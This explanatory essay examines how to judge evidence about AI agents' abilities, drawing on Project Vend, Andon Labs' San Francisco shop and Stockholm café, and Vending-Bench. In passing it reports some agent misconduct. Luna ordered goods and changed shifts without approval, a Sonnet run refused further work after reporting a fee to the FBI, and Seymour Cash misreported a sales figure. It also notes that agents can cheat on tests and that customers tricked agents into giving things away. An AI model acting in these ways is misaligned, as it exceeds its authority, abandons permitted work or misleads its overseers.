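# Measuring what AI agents can do: sample size, selective reporting and the limits of demonstrations

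## What a demonstration shows and what an evaluation measures

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a terminal. Evidence of what agents can do comes mainly from demonstrations and evaluations. A demonstration is a published account of one or a few attempts, chosen or staged to show what an agent can do. An evaluation gives an agent set tasks under stated conditions and scores the results, usually over many attempts. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describe agent evaluations as tests of whether a model can use tools, over repeated turns of action and feedback, to solve complex problems such as debugging software.

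Demonstrations and evaluations overlap. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues survey ten long projects, including a C compiler, a web browser and Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the office of its developer, Anthropic. They count such a project as an "open-world evaluation" if the people behind it publicly document what the agent did and what humans did.

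Take an invented case. A company gives an agent $1,000, an email account and charge of a small shop. A month later the shop holds $1,400 in cash and stock, and the company publishes the figure. Even if the accounts are in perfect order, a reader could take that profit as support for any of four claims:

1. The agent can make a profit in this shop at least once.
2. The agent makes a profit in this shop with some probability, for instance in eight months out of ten.
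3. The agent does better in this shop than another agent, or a person, would.
4. The agent would make a profit in other shops.

If the account is true, one profitable month is enough to show that an AI agent can keep a shop in profit for a month. Later losses would not change that.

One profitable month leaves the probability that an agent will profit in any given month almost entirely unknown. An agent that profits in nine months out of ten could easily produce that result, but so could one that profits in three out of ten. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true rate, and after a single month the range is very wide.

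The agent's $400 means little without a baseline, meaning a human, simple program or earlier system to compare it with. A shopkeeper who reordered whatever sold last week might have earned $600 from the same premises. The shopkeeper's earnings also vary from month to month, so comparing one month of each would still be a weak test.

A test in one shop, however many months it lasts, can't replace a test across a sample of shops. This shop may have had loyal customers who worked upstairs and no competitor within a mile. NIST, the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, NIST's report AI 800-3 separates accuracy on the questions in the set from accuracy across a broader population of similar questions. Generalising from a test to real use is harder still. Researchers at Princeton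 put 14 models through more than 500 benchmark runs and say their preliminary findings are consistent with field reports of a gap between agents' benchmark scores and their performance once deployed.

### Agents, tasks and runs

In all four claims, "the agent" means a language model together with its scaffold, the code, prompts and tools that let the model act. A model alone only turns text into more text. In the shop, the scaffold would include the job instructions, the email and ordering tools, the file where the agent keeps notes from day to day, and the loop that feeds each result back to the model and prompts it for the next step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) likewise defines an agent as one model paired with one scaffold.

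Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, add the choices users make when they set an agent to work. They gave agents four scientific tasks, such as using images to estimate the redshift of galaxies, which indicates their distance. They varied the agent's instructions, its time limit, which model it used and two other settings. The instructions had the largest effect on the results, larger than the time limit or the size of the model. "Claude made a profit" is therefore an incomplete description of the shop, since the same model might have lost money with different instructions.

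A task is a job with a defined starting point and a test of success. For example, an agent might start with $1,000, trade for a month and succeed if it ends with more. The test harness is the software that sets up the task, runs the agent and scores the result. (Wiedmann and colleagues use "harness" to mean the scaffold, and the glossary in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* has both an "evaluation harness" and an "agent harness".) In a simulated shop, a test harness can do all of this automatically, but in a real shop people do part of the work, such as stocking the shelves or checking the till.

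A run is one complete attempt by one agent at one task. The month in the shop is one run, however many sales and messages it contains. A thousand sales may provide a good deal of evidence about how the agent handles customers, but they all share the same opening decision about stock, the same regular customers and the same month's weather, so they are far from a thousand separate tests of whether the agent can run a shop. The run log is the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results.

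The success rate is the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in one run under stated conditions. An evaluator can't observe this rate directly, but can estimate it from a set of runs, such as seven successes in ten. The rate varies by task. In Anthropic's illustration, the same agent might succeed 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. The rate also depends on the threshold for success. A shop that ends the month with a one-dollar profit succeeds if the task requires any profit but fails if it requires enough to pay the rent, which is a good reason to set the threshold before the run starts.

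### Why identical runs differ

An agent doesn't always do the same thing in the same situation, and the situation can change, so one run isn't enough to determine its success rate on a task.

A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then drawing one, so a second run can differ at any point. A setting called temperature controls how readily it draws less likely tokens, and at temperature zero it should always take the most likely one. In practice, its answers can vary even then. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one model gave 80 different answers when sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and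 eight said "New York City".

The main cause was how busy the server was. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes requests from several users together, and the size of the group affects that order. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can determine which one the model picks. The engineers rewrote the calculations so that the size of the group no longer affected the result, and all 1,000 answers came out the same, though the model ran more slowly.

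That fix applies only to the model. The agent's surroundings also change. For example, a web page may load slowly, a supplier may raise a price, or a customer may ask for something unusual. In a real shop, nobody can rerun the month from the same starting point with the same customers.

Small differences then grow, because each new token depends on all the text before it. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which one agent, at temperature zero, had to add a feature to Django, a widely used package for building websites. The agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run continued with a plan to "search" for the relevant code and the other with a plan to "check" it. The first run looked inside a single file and put the change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, learned more about the code and succeeded.

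Running a shop gives an agent many more points at which its runs can diverge. An agent that happens to pick the cheaper of two suppliers on day two may have empty shelves on day nine, and by day twenty it may be dealing with complaints that it would never have received in another run. Consistent with this, results in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long jobs in business software, varied most on complex tasks that involved several applications and least on simple operations in one. Agents also notice mistakes and recover from them, so a longer task need not produce more varied results. But *SaaS-Bench* warns that an agent with variable results can look strong or weak depending on which run one picks.

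The variation can be large. Wiedmann and colleagues collected more than 18,000 runs and found that, among runs that made a genuine attempt, repeating the same set-up accounted for about 54% of the variance in scores, more than all their changes to instructions, time, model and other settings combined. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) examined a system already in use at a company, which looks up documents to answer questions. The study ran 739 questions ten times each and traced most of the divergence to an early step, when the system plans what to look up.

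### The four claims in one experiment

One experiment repeated its runs enough times to show that one of the four claims can be true when another is false. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late and asked them to improve it. They combined three scaffolds with two models and ran each of the six agents 52 times. They scored every program on a million flights that the agents never saw. The score is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. The original program scored 0.7148.

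All 302 runs that followed the task's rules beat the original, some of them only just. On this task, a single run would have correctly shown that an agent could beat the original and given a fair hint of how likely it was to do so. Small samples were much less reliable for comparing agents. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two agents built on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28 to 44% of the possible draws, which at the upper end is not much better than a coin toss.

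Testing on flights from another year was the equivalent of testing in "other shops". The million test flights and the flights the agents had used to check their work all came from 2006. On flights from 2007, the improvement was a third as large, and 33 of 446 rule-abiding programs did worse than the original. That count includes further runs with a larger model. These figures come from one task and one dataset, and a shop would get different ones. Still, an evaluator who stopped at the first encouraging result would have been right about one of the claims and known little about the others.

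### Average and best-case performance

The same 52 runs of one agent can also support two accurate claims about its performance. In that experiment, the agent with the highest average improved the score by about 0.031 on average and by about 0.055 in the best of its rule-abiding runs. A user should expect the average from one attempt, while the best run shows what the agent can reach when things go well.

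Kapoor and colleagues defend studying best cases. They argue that dozens or hundreds of tasks are necessary only for measuring average performance. Someone who wants early warning of what agents may soon do widely needs to know what an agent can accomplish with ample resources and with help getting past incidental obstacles, such as a web form that blocks automated visitors. For that purpose, one success is informative, and an average lowered by trivial failures can mislead. A shop owner, who has to live through the bad months, needs to know the average and would benefit from knowing the worst case too.

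A single successful run shows that an agent's best performance is at least that good, but a single failure shows very little about it, since the next attempt might succeed. The best result also tends to improve with more attempts even when the agent doesn't change, so a published best result is more informative when the publisher also reports the number of attempts.

### Random error and bias

Two kinds of error can make a published result differ from the truth, and more runs reduce only one of them, random error. Random error comes from chance, such as which words the model happens to generate or which customers happen to come in that week. It raises some results and lowers others, so its effect on the average shrinks as runs accumulate. The runs have to be independent for this to work fully. Anthropic gives the example of several runs that fail because the test computer is short of memory.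 Because these failures share one cause, they are much weaker evidence about the agent than the same number of unrelated failures would be.

Bias pushes results in one direction, and repeating the test does not remove it. Suppose the shop's accounts leave out what the company pays to use the model. Every month then looks better than it was, and after a hundred months the evaluator has a very precise figure that is too high. Such biases can be larger than any plausible effect of luck. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, where the scoring rejected some correct answers and some instructions were ambiguous. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, it scored 95%. Anthropic does not say how much each change contributed, but more runs of the original test would only have made the 42% figure more precise.

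Four sources of bias matter most for demonstrations. The first is selective reporting, as when a company tries five shops and publishes only the one that made money. The second is human help. If someone restarts the agent, corrects it or stops a foolish order, the result partly reflects that person's judgement. The third is misleading wording, such as saying an agent "ran a business" when it set prices and staff did everything else. The fourth is faulty scoring, which counts failures as successes or the reverse. Hamin and Edelman warn that agents can even use their tools to cheat on a test.

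Whether human help biases a result depends on the claim. If two assistants restock the shelves and talk the agent out of bad purchases, the profit is sound evidence of how well the agent runs a shop with their help, but misleading as evidence of how well it would do alone.

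## Real shops run by AI agents

The best-known shops run by AI agents all come from one small company, Andon Labs of San Francisco, which tests agents by giving them real jobs. It was Anthropic's partner in Project Vend, which began in 2025 with a fridge in Anthropic's office and later included a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. In each case an agent chose the stock, set the prices and directed the people who did all the physical work.

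### Project Vend, phase one

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes a shop made up of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month under the name Claudius. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and use Slack to message its customers, who were Anthropic employees.

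Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge, and the agent's instructions set an hourly fee for their labour. The staff also posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent. The customers and drinks were real, but the email tool could not send real emails, so part of the supply chain was staged.

The shop lost money because Claudius, the agent running it, made poor decisions about pricing and sales. When staff started asking for tungsten cubes, Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when it bought a large batch of them to sell at a loss. Claudius also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, it announced the end of discount codes but was offering them again within days. Another customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which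 cost $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

One night at the end of March 2025, the agent also invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic could not say what set this off. It would not predict from one example that such identity crises will be common among agents, but it thought the episode showed how unpredictable models can be over long stretches of work.

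Anthropic judged that Claudius fell short of what one would expect from a human manager, and added that it would not hire the agent. But no person ran the same shop for a month, so the evaluators could only compare Claudius with a manager they imagined. A human might have lost money there too, because the shop sold Coke Zero for $3 beside an office fridge that held the same drink for free, and customers tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could. But Claudius also turned down an $85 profit on a six-pack, which a human shopkeeper would surely have taken.

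### Phase two and the missing control shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on the second phase, shows that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared six months later. The business had added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Anthropic had also replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later with Sonnet 4.5, but the shop's recovery does not by itself measure how much the models had improved.

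Several things changed besides the models. Claudius received a database of customers and orders, a proper web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering, and a display of what it had paid for each item in stock. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. A second agent, Seymour Cash, became its chief executive, and a third, Clothius, took over T-shirts and other branded goods. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it much easier to earn a profit on tungsten cubes. The customers, Anthropic's staff, had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts.

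Any of these could have raised profits. To separate their effects, Anthropic would have needed a control shop, a comparable shop run over the same months with one thing left unchanged. For example, a shop with the new tools and the old model would have shown what the tools could do by themselves. Project Vend had no such shop. It also had no clean before-and-after comparison, since Anthropic says that it kept changing the system throughout and that the boundary between the phases is blurred.

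One could easily credit the shop's improved finances to its chief executive, Seymour Cash, when other changes may have been responsible. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the whole price of the item. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started to make money in spite of its chief executive.

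Anthropic gives more credit to the compulsory checks. That is plausible, because in phase one the agent quoted prices without looking up its costs, and an agent that has to look up a cost is less likely to sell below it. This is evidence of how the improvement could have happened, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the checks, or whether Sonnet 4.5 would have looked up the costs without being told to.

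Even the disappearance of loss-making weeks doesn't clearly show that the agent improved, because Anthropic's profit chart combines all the locations. As an invented example, if a machine's weekly profit follows a bell curve with an average of $50 and a standard deviation of $100, it will lose money in about 31% of weeks. Four such machines with independent results will have a combined weekly profit that averages $200, with a standard deviation of $200. They will lose money overall in only about 16% of weeks, about half as often as one machine, even if the agent is no better.

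The agents' own messages are a poor substitute for financial accounts. In one message that Anthropic reproduces, Seymour Cash reported sales of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, but the correct gap was $12,350.80.

The report supports a more modest claim. By late 2025, a set of agents could keep a few office vending machines mostly in profit, given these tools and people to stock the shelves, approve purchases and rescue the agents from bad deals. In one such rescue, Claudius and Seymour were both ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

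### The Wall Street Journal's machine

As the novelty of tricking Claudius wore off in the office, Anthropic gave a machine to reporters at the Wall Street Journal so that new people could try to trick it. The reporters tried the set-ups from both phases. The agent was supposed to order stock, set prices and make a profit. According to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026), people quickly manipulated it, and Anthropic acknowledges that the reporters found creative ways to get things for free.

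In *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence*, an article for the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, Saporiti calls the newsroom machine a failure. It did fail as a business, but it served Anthropic's purpose of finding weaknesses. A newsroom was a sensible place to look for them because it was full of people hoping for a good story.

The newsroom was also the closest Project Vend came to a fair comparison of the two phases, since both set-ups faced the same kind of customer. But it compared how well they resisted trickery, which may have little to do with how well they traded. And if the reporters dealt with the older set-up first, they already had some practice when they got to the newer one.

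### Andon Market

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna initially used Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to SFist (2026), a local news site, and its instructions were to turn a profit without spending more than the $100,000.

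Luna interviewed and hired two employees, found painters through the review site Yelp and chose a stock of books, games, prints and many candles. People at Andon Labs signed the lease and obtained the permits. They are also the employees' legal employer and deal with personnel matters, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name, reports that the agent ordered tinned seafood and changed shifts without approval, but turned to "the Board" when the checkout tool broke.

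The first month went badly by most accounts. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reported that the shop had lost $13,000 since opening and had closed for three days because Luna had not scheduled anyone to work. Luna had also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale. A New York Times reporter found no sign on the front and no price tags inside (*What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?*, published in Malaysia by The Star, 2026).

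In the same month, Pena (2026), in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, quoted a co-founder as saying that Luna was now making a profit. The two reports could both be true, because a shop that has lost $13,000 since it opened, including what it spent on paint and shelves, can still take in more than it spends on a particular day. A claim of profit is hard to interpret without knowing the period and the costs it covers.

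KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely. The shop missed that forecast. After about five months, just over $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (mid-September 2026), a German retail news article that draws on reports by T3n and Spiegel. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about the same amount for the use of Claude.

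Luna estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to Bloomberg. Sales of $20,000 over 150 days come to about $133 a day, which would not cover the daily rent of $250. High prices may be part of the problem. According to etailment, the shop listed a history of the atomic bomb at $48, when the usual price is $25.

The true loss is probably larger than the $40,000 missing from the budget. If the takings went back into the budget, the shop spent about $60,000 in five months. Rent of $37,500 and an AI bill of $20,000 would leave only $2,500 for stock, painters, furniture and wages. Andon Market's website lists opening hours totalling 56 a week, and a single attendant at an assumed $20 an hour would have cost more than $24,000 over the period. A few rent-free months could explain some of the gap, but Andon Labs more likely paid some of the bills from another account.

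Luna was too lenient as a manager. etailment reports that it gave no warning for 27 late arrivals. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna first had to be reminded of the attendance policy it had written itself. Andon Labs also stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law. Without those corrections the shop might also have had legal costs, which a forecast based on its accounts would not have included.

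### The Stockholm café

Andon Café opened on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026). Its manager is an agent named Mona, built on Google's Gemini, reportedly Gemini 3.1 Pro (Qahwa World, *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*). Andon Labs gave Mona a lease, some starting capital and the instruction to run the café profitably. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* describes how Mona applied for permits, wrote the menu, found suppliers and hired two people. One of them had thought the job advertisement was a joke because it appeared on 1 April.

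Mona, the manager, had never seen the kitchen and ordered supplies that didn't suit it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Andon Labs' own account of the first week, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its oddest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

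On 15 May the payments news site PYMNTS covered these weeks in *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, with photographs from the same month, reported that the agent seemed to be struggling to turn a profit. A reader of both could reasonably think that one of them had its facts wrong.

The sales figures from PYMNTS and Daily Sabah agree quite well. PYMNTS gives revenue of over $4,000 in the first fourteen days, or about $286 a day. At that pace the café would have reached Daily Sabah's figure of $5,700 after about 20 days, in the second week of May. Unlike PYMNTS, Daily Sabah also reports that less than $5,000 of the original budget was left in the bank. That balance shows roughly how long the café can keep going, which sales alone do not, but it can mislead too, because a new business pays for deposits and equipment long before it earns the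 money back.

"Boomed" is hard to justify on the sales figure alone, because a café in its first fortnight has no earlier sales to compare with, and the accounts include no comparison with other new cafés in the neighbourhood. Some of the income also came from two unusual deals. A customer who wanted to give away coffee paid $952 for 300 codes that people could exchange for a drink, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the $4,000 includes both deals, they supplied nearly a third of it. The codes were prepaid, at about $3.17 a cup, so the café might still have had to make most of that coffee.

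The café was still open in June, after two months in business. *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), a Nextgov column, describes a visit to the café, which looked like any other from the street. But how long a café lasts depends on its owner's patience as well as its manager's skill.

### The four businesses side by side

Leaving aside the newsroom machine, whose purpose was to attract trickery, the experiments compare as follows.

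| | Project Vend, phase one | Project Vend, phase two | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at opening | Gemini, reportedly 3.1 Pro |
| Length | About a month | Several months of 2025 | About five months to the September report | About three weeks to the May reports |
| Sites | One fridge | Four machines in three cities | One shop | One café |
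| Money at stake | The stock of a small fridge | A quarterly sales target of $15,000 | $100,000, plus a lease at $7,500 a month | Starting capital and a lease |
| What people did | Restocked, posed as the wholesaler | Restocked, approved purchases, undid bad deals | Signed the lease, employed and served alongside the staff, enforced labour law | Provided the premises, made and served the coffee |
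| Outcome | Lost money | Few loss-making weeks | Just over $60,000 left, about $20,000 in sales | Over $5,700 in sales, under $5,000 left |
| Baseline | None | Phase one, with nearly everything changed | None | None |
| Main accounts | Anthropic | Anthropic | Press, including etailment | Andon Labs and press, including Daily Sabah |

The results in the outcome row don't rank the agents, because their businesses had different costs. The office fridges were rent-free, while Andon Market's rent alone exceeded its sales. A better agent can easily show a worse result if its rent is higher. Gemini and Claude also never ran the same business, so comparing the café with the shop doesn't show which is the better manager.

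The evidence is weakest on baselines. New shops run by people also often lose money in their first months. Judging Luna fairly requires at least a rough estimate of how a person with $100,000 and the same lease would have done by September, and nobody has published one.

### The effects of publicity

When newspapers cover a shop because an AI runs it, the publicity can change the shop's results in ways unrelated to the agent's ability. Statisticians call such an outside influence a confound, because its effect is mixed up with the one they want to measure.

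The most obvious confound is novelty demand, from customers who come because of the AI. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reported that some customers had made a special trip after hearing about the experiment, while others learned of it only as they walked in. The shop, Andon Market, promoted itself on its website as San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique and listed its appearances in the New York Times, USA Today and NBC News. An unknown boutique selling the same candles would not have had this free advertising.

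The same may be true of the café's $317 pastry. A start-up that pays to put its name on a pastry probably wants some of the publicity, and a café with a human manager would have had less publicity to sell. Making use of publicity is part of a shopkeeper's job, so it would be unfair to subtract all of this income. But the hundredth AI-run café would not earn it, so it is weak evidence about whether agents can run cafés in general.

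Novelty also doesn't guarantee sales. Sightseers may talk to Luna on the phone and leave without buying anything. To measure the effect of novelty, Andon Labs would need to know why people came and what they spent, or to run a similar shop without telling anyone about the AI, which would raise ethical problems. The effect should also fade, so the opening weeks, when most of the reporters came, are the least reliable guide to normal business.

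Customers who try to trick the agent make it look worse at running a shop. In Project Vend, Anthropic's employees asked Claudius for discounts, tried to buy gold bars below the market price and convinced it that they had elected one of their colleagues as its chief executive. Ordinary shops also have dishonest customers, but seldom so many AI specialists who treat tricking the seller as a challenge. Project Vend is therefore a demanding test of security, but it understates how well the agent would do with honest customers. Tricks also complicate comparisons over time, because a shop will earn more once its customers get bored of cheating it, even if the agent hasn't changed.

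A shop's survival is normally decent evidence that the business works, but Andon Market's survival is mainly evidence that the experiment still has funding, because its owner, Andon Labs, covers the losses. Andon Labs signed the three-year lease, which comes to $270,000 in full, nearly three times what Luna had to spend. A shopkeeper who had put in their own savings might have cut the opening hours, dropped products that sold slowly or closed by the summer. Luna could continue because Andon Labs wanted to see what would happen next.

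The people in the shop also know that it is an experiment. "We're not pushing sales," the store lead, Felix Johnson, told Axios. He and his colleagues were there to see what went right and wrong. That attitude is reasonable in a research project, but it could lower the revenue that others use to judge the agent.

Curious visitors and an indulgent owner make the agent's results look better, while tricksters and a relaxed sales floor make them look worse. Readers can't tell from the published figures which effect is larger, and running the same famous shop for more months would not settle it.

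### What the experimenters wanted to find out

Andon Market's losses are consistent with what its founders say they want from the shop. When it opened, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson said they did not expect it to be lucrative, according to SFist, which drew on a Business Insider report. Observer reports that they are using the shop to learn what Luna can and cannot handle, and will use what they learn to build better benchmarks. Petersson has said that the parts that don't work provide "information on how far away we are" from a fully automated organisation. In Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026), Backlund said the goal was to understand how models behave in situations that will become common.

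A single shop can reveal many failures. One café is enough to show that an agent may order eggs it cannot cook, and no control group is needed to see that Luna lost track of its own attendance policy. Designers can now test for these failures, some of which might never have come up in a simulation such as Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, because its developers would have had to think of them first.

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, wrote that the shop had no clear purpose except to market the start-up behind it, and conceded that his own article was helping. A company can run a shop both to study agents and to benefit from the publicity, but the publicity gives it a reason to prefer striking stories to dull ones.

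The founders have also gone further than their evidence. Petersson told a conference for executives that, after a year, he did not think humans could run the office vending business much better (Fortune, 2026). He may be right, since a fridge full of snacks can only make so much money, but testing the claim would require a person to run the same machines, and Project Vend offers no such comparison.

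Andon Labs has since tried a format with more than one attempt, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit with real customers. Its page shows 15 of these ventures, including a service for same-day funeral programmes. Ten had made no sales, the other five had made 12 in total, and each of the 15 had lost between $18 and $503. Small online ventures differ from a boutique in too many ways for these results to explain Luna's. But if Andon Labs had shown only the two businesses with four sales each, readers would have had a much more favourable impression of what the agents could do.

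## Simulated shops and repeated runs

An evaluator can restart a simulated shop from the same day with the same money, which isn't possible with a real shop. *Vending-Bench*, published in February 2025 by the founders of Andon Labs, had nine language models each run a simulated vending machine five times (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). Developers have since replaced all nine models, but the results still show that the ranking of agents can depend on how an evaluator summarizes several runs.

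### How Vending-Bench works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It searches the web for products and wholesalers, places orders by email, sets prices and collects the cash. A second AI agent stands in for the person who would fill the machine. The main agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, though it can keep notes. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

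When the agent writes to a wholesaler, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes the reply using facts about the real company from a web search. A formula determines how much customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o supplies a normal price, the usual daily sales at that price and a price elasticity, which measures how sharply sales fall as the price rises. Suppose a soda normally costs $2 and sells ten cans a day, with an elasticity of 1.5. A price of $2.20 is 10% above normal, so sales fall by 15%, to 8.5 cans. The simulation then adjusts for the weekday, the month and the weather, rewards a varied selection and adds random noise.

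The score is the agent's net worth at the end of the run. This includes its cash, any money still in the machine, and its unsold stock valued at the wholesale price.

### Average profit and the share of profitable runs

The table gives the results for four of the models and for one person who did the same task.

| | Runs | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Runs that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
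| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 5 | $906.86 | $369.05 | 4 |
| Human | 1 | $844.05 | $844.05 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | $582.33 | $420.50 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5 | $571.85 | $476.00 | 1 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean is more than twice o3-mini's because of three large results, although o3-mini made a profit more often. Sonnet's five runs add up to about $11,090. Its two unprofitable runs ended between $476 and $500 each, so the three profitable ones must have averaged about $3,375. o3-mini's one unprofitable run ended at $369.05, and its other four averaged about $1,041.

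Gemini 1.5 Flash is a more extreme case. Its mean profit was $72, but none of its five runs made a profit close to that. Four collapsed within days without a sale, so they must have ended at or below $500. To produce that mean, the fifth must have ended between $859 and $956.

Results measured in money are often skewed like this, because an agent with $500 can lose no more than $500 but can gain thousands. A few big successes pull the mean well above the typical result. The mean is still the right figure for an owner with a hundred machines, whose total profit depends on it. An owner with one machine also needs to know how often the agent loses money, and how much.

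Even that owner should probably have chosen Sonnet, which lost at most $24 in a failed run, while o3-mini lost $131. o3-mini had four profitable runs and Sonnet had three, but a difference of one run is weak evidence that o3-mini was more reliable.

The failed runs lost little money partly because the simulation's clock moves only when the agent uses a tool. An agent that gives up therefore stops paying the fee, whereas a real shop would still owe rent. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent decided that its business had closed, reported the $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to do anything more. It had lost $24 by then. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent wrote its commands as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so none of them took effect.

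Repeated runs also help explain failures. Backlund and Petersson compared run logs and found the same misunderstanding behind failures by Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent received an email with a delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had arrived and tried to stock them, but got an error because the delivery came later in the day. Checking again a few hours later would have solved the problem, but the agents looked for someone to complain to instead.

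### Cash and unsold stock

Seven of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with a higher net worth than they started with, but only one of the ten, a Sonnet run, ended with more than $500 in cash. An evaluator could therefore report a success rate of 70% or 10% from the same runs, depending on whether they counted net worth or cash.

The run with the most cash was not the run with the highest net worth, in which Sonnet kept ordering new products when the machine ran low, although it already had stock in storage. Net worth counts unsold products at cost, whether or not anyone will buy them. Backlund and Petersson also write that every model went bankrupt in some run, but their table gives Sonnet's lowest net worth as $476. Both can be true only if a bankrupt agent had run out of cash while it still owned plenty of stock.

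Counting only cash can be unfair in the other direction, because any healthy shop keeps goods on its shelves. This is less unfair if the agent knows the rule and the closing date in advance, since it can sell off its stock in the final weeks.

### One person's result

The human baseline in Vending-Bench comes from one person, who had never seen the task, played for five hours and finished with $844.05. That person ranks first in the table's column for worst results, partly because they had only one run, while each agent had five chances to do badly. Backlund and Petersson acknowledge this, but they expect that people would vary much less than the agents did. Their evidence includes the participant's opinion that bankruptcy would have been very unlikely. Gemini 2.0 Pro's row may also come from a single run, because its mean and lowest net worth are identical, at $273.70.

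The comparison with o3-mini also mixes different lengths of time. The person played 67 simulated days, was still making sales at the end, and gained about $5.10 a day. o3-mini kept selling for 86 days on average and gained about $4.70 a day over that period. So o3-mini finished ahead of the person but earned money more slowly. Sonnet gained almost $17 a day on the same measure, which makes its lead over this one beginner much more convincing. These results don't show how Sonnet would have compared with an experienced vending operator.

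### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs has since replaced the benchmark with a harder one, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which the agent again starts with $500 but trades for a simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge it, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The score is now the year-end bank balance, and the agent is told in its instructions that nothing else counts.

In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with an average balance of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken Astra with $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

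The September leaderboard puts a ± figure beside each average: $1,074 for Astra, $2,094 for Opus 5 and $1,181 for Opus 4.7. Such a figure can be a standard deviation, which describes how widely single runs spread around their average, or a standard error, which is the typical distance between the average of five runs and the agent's true average. With five runs, the standard error is a little under half the standard deviation.

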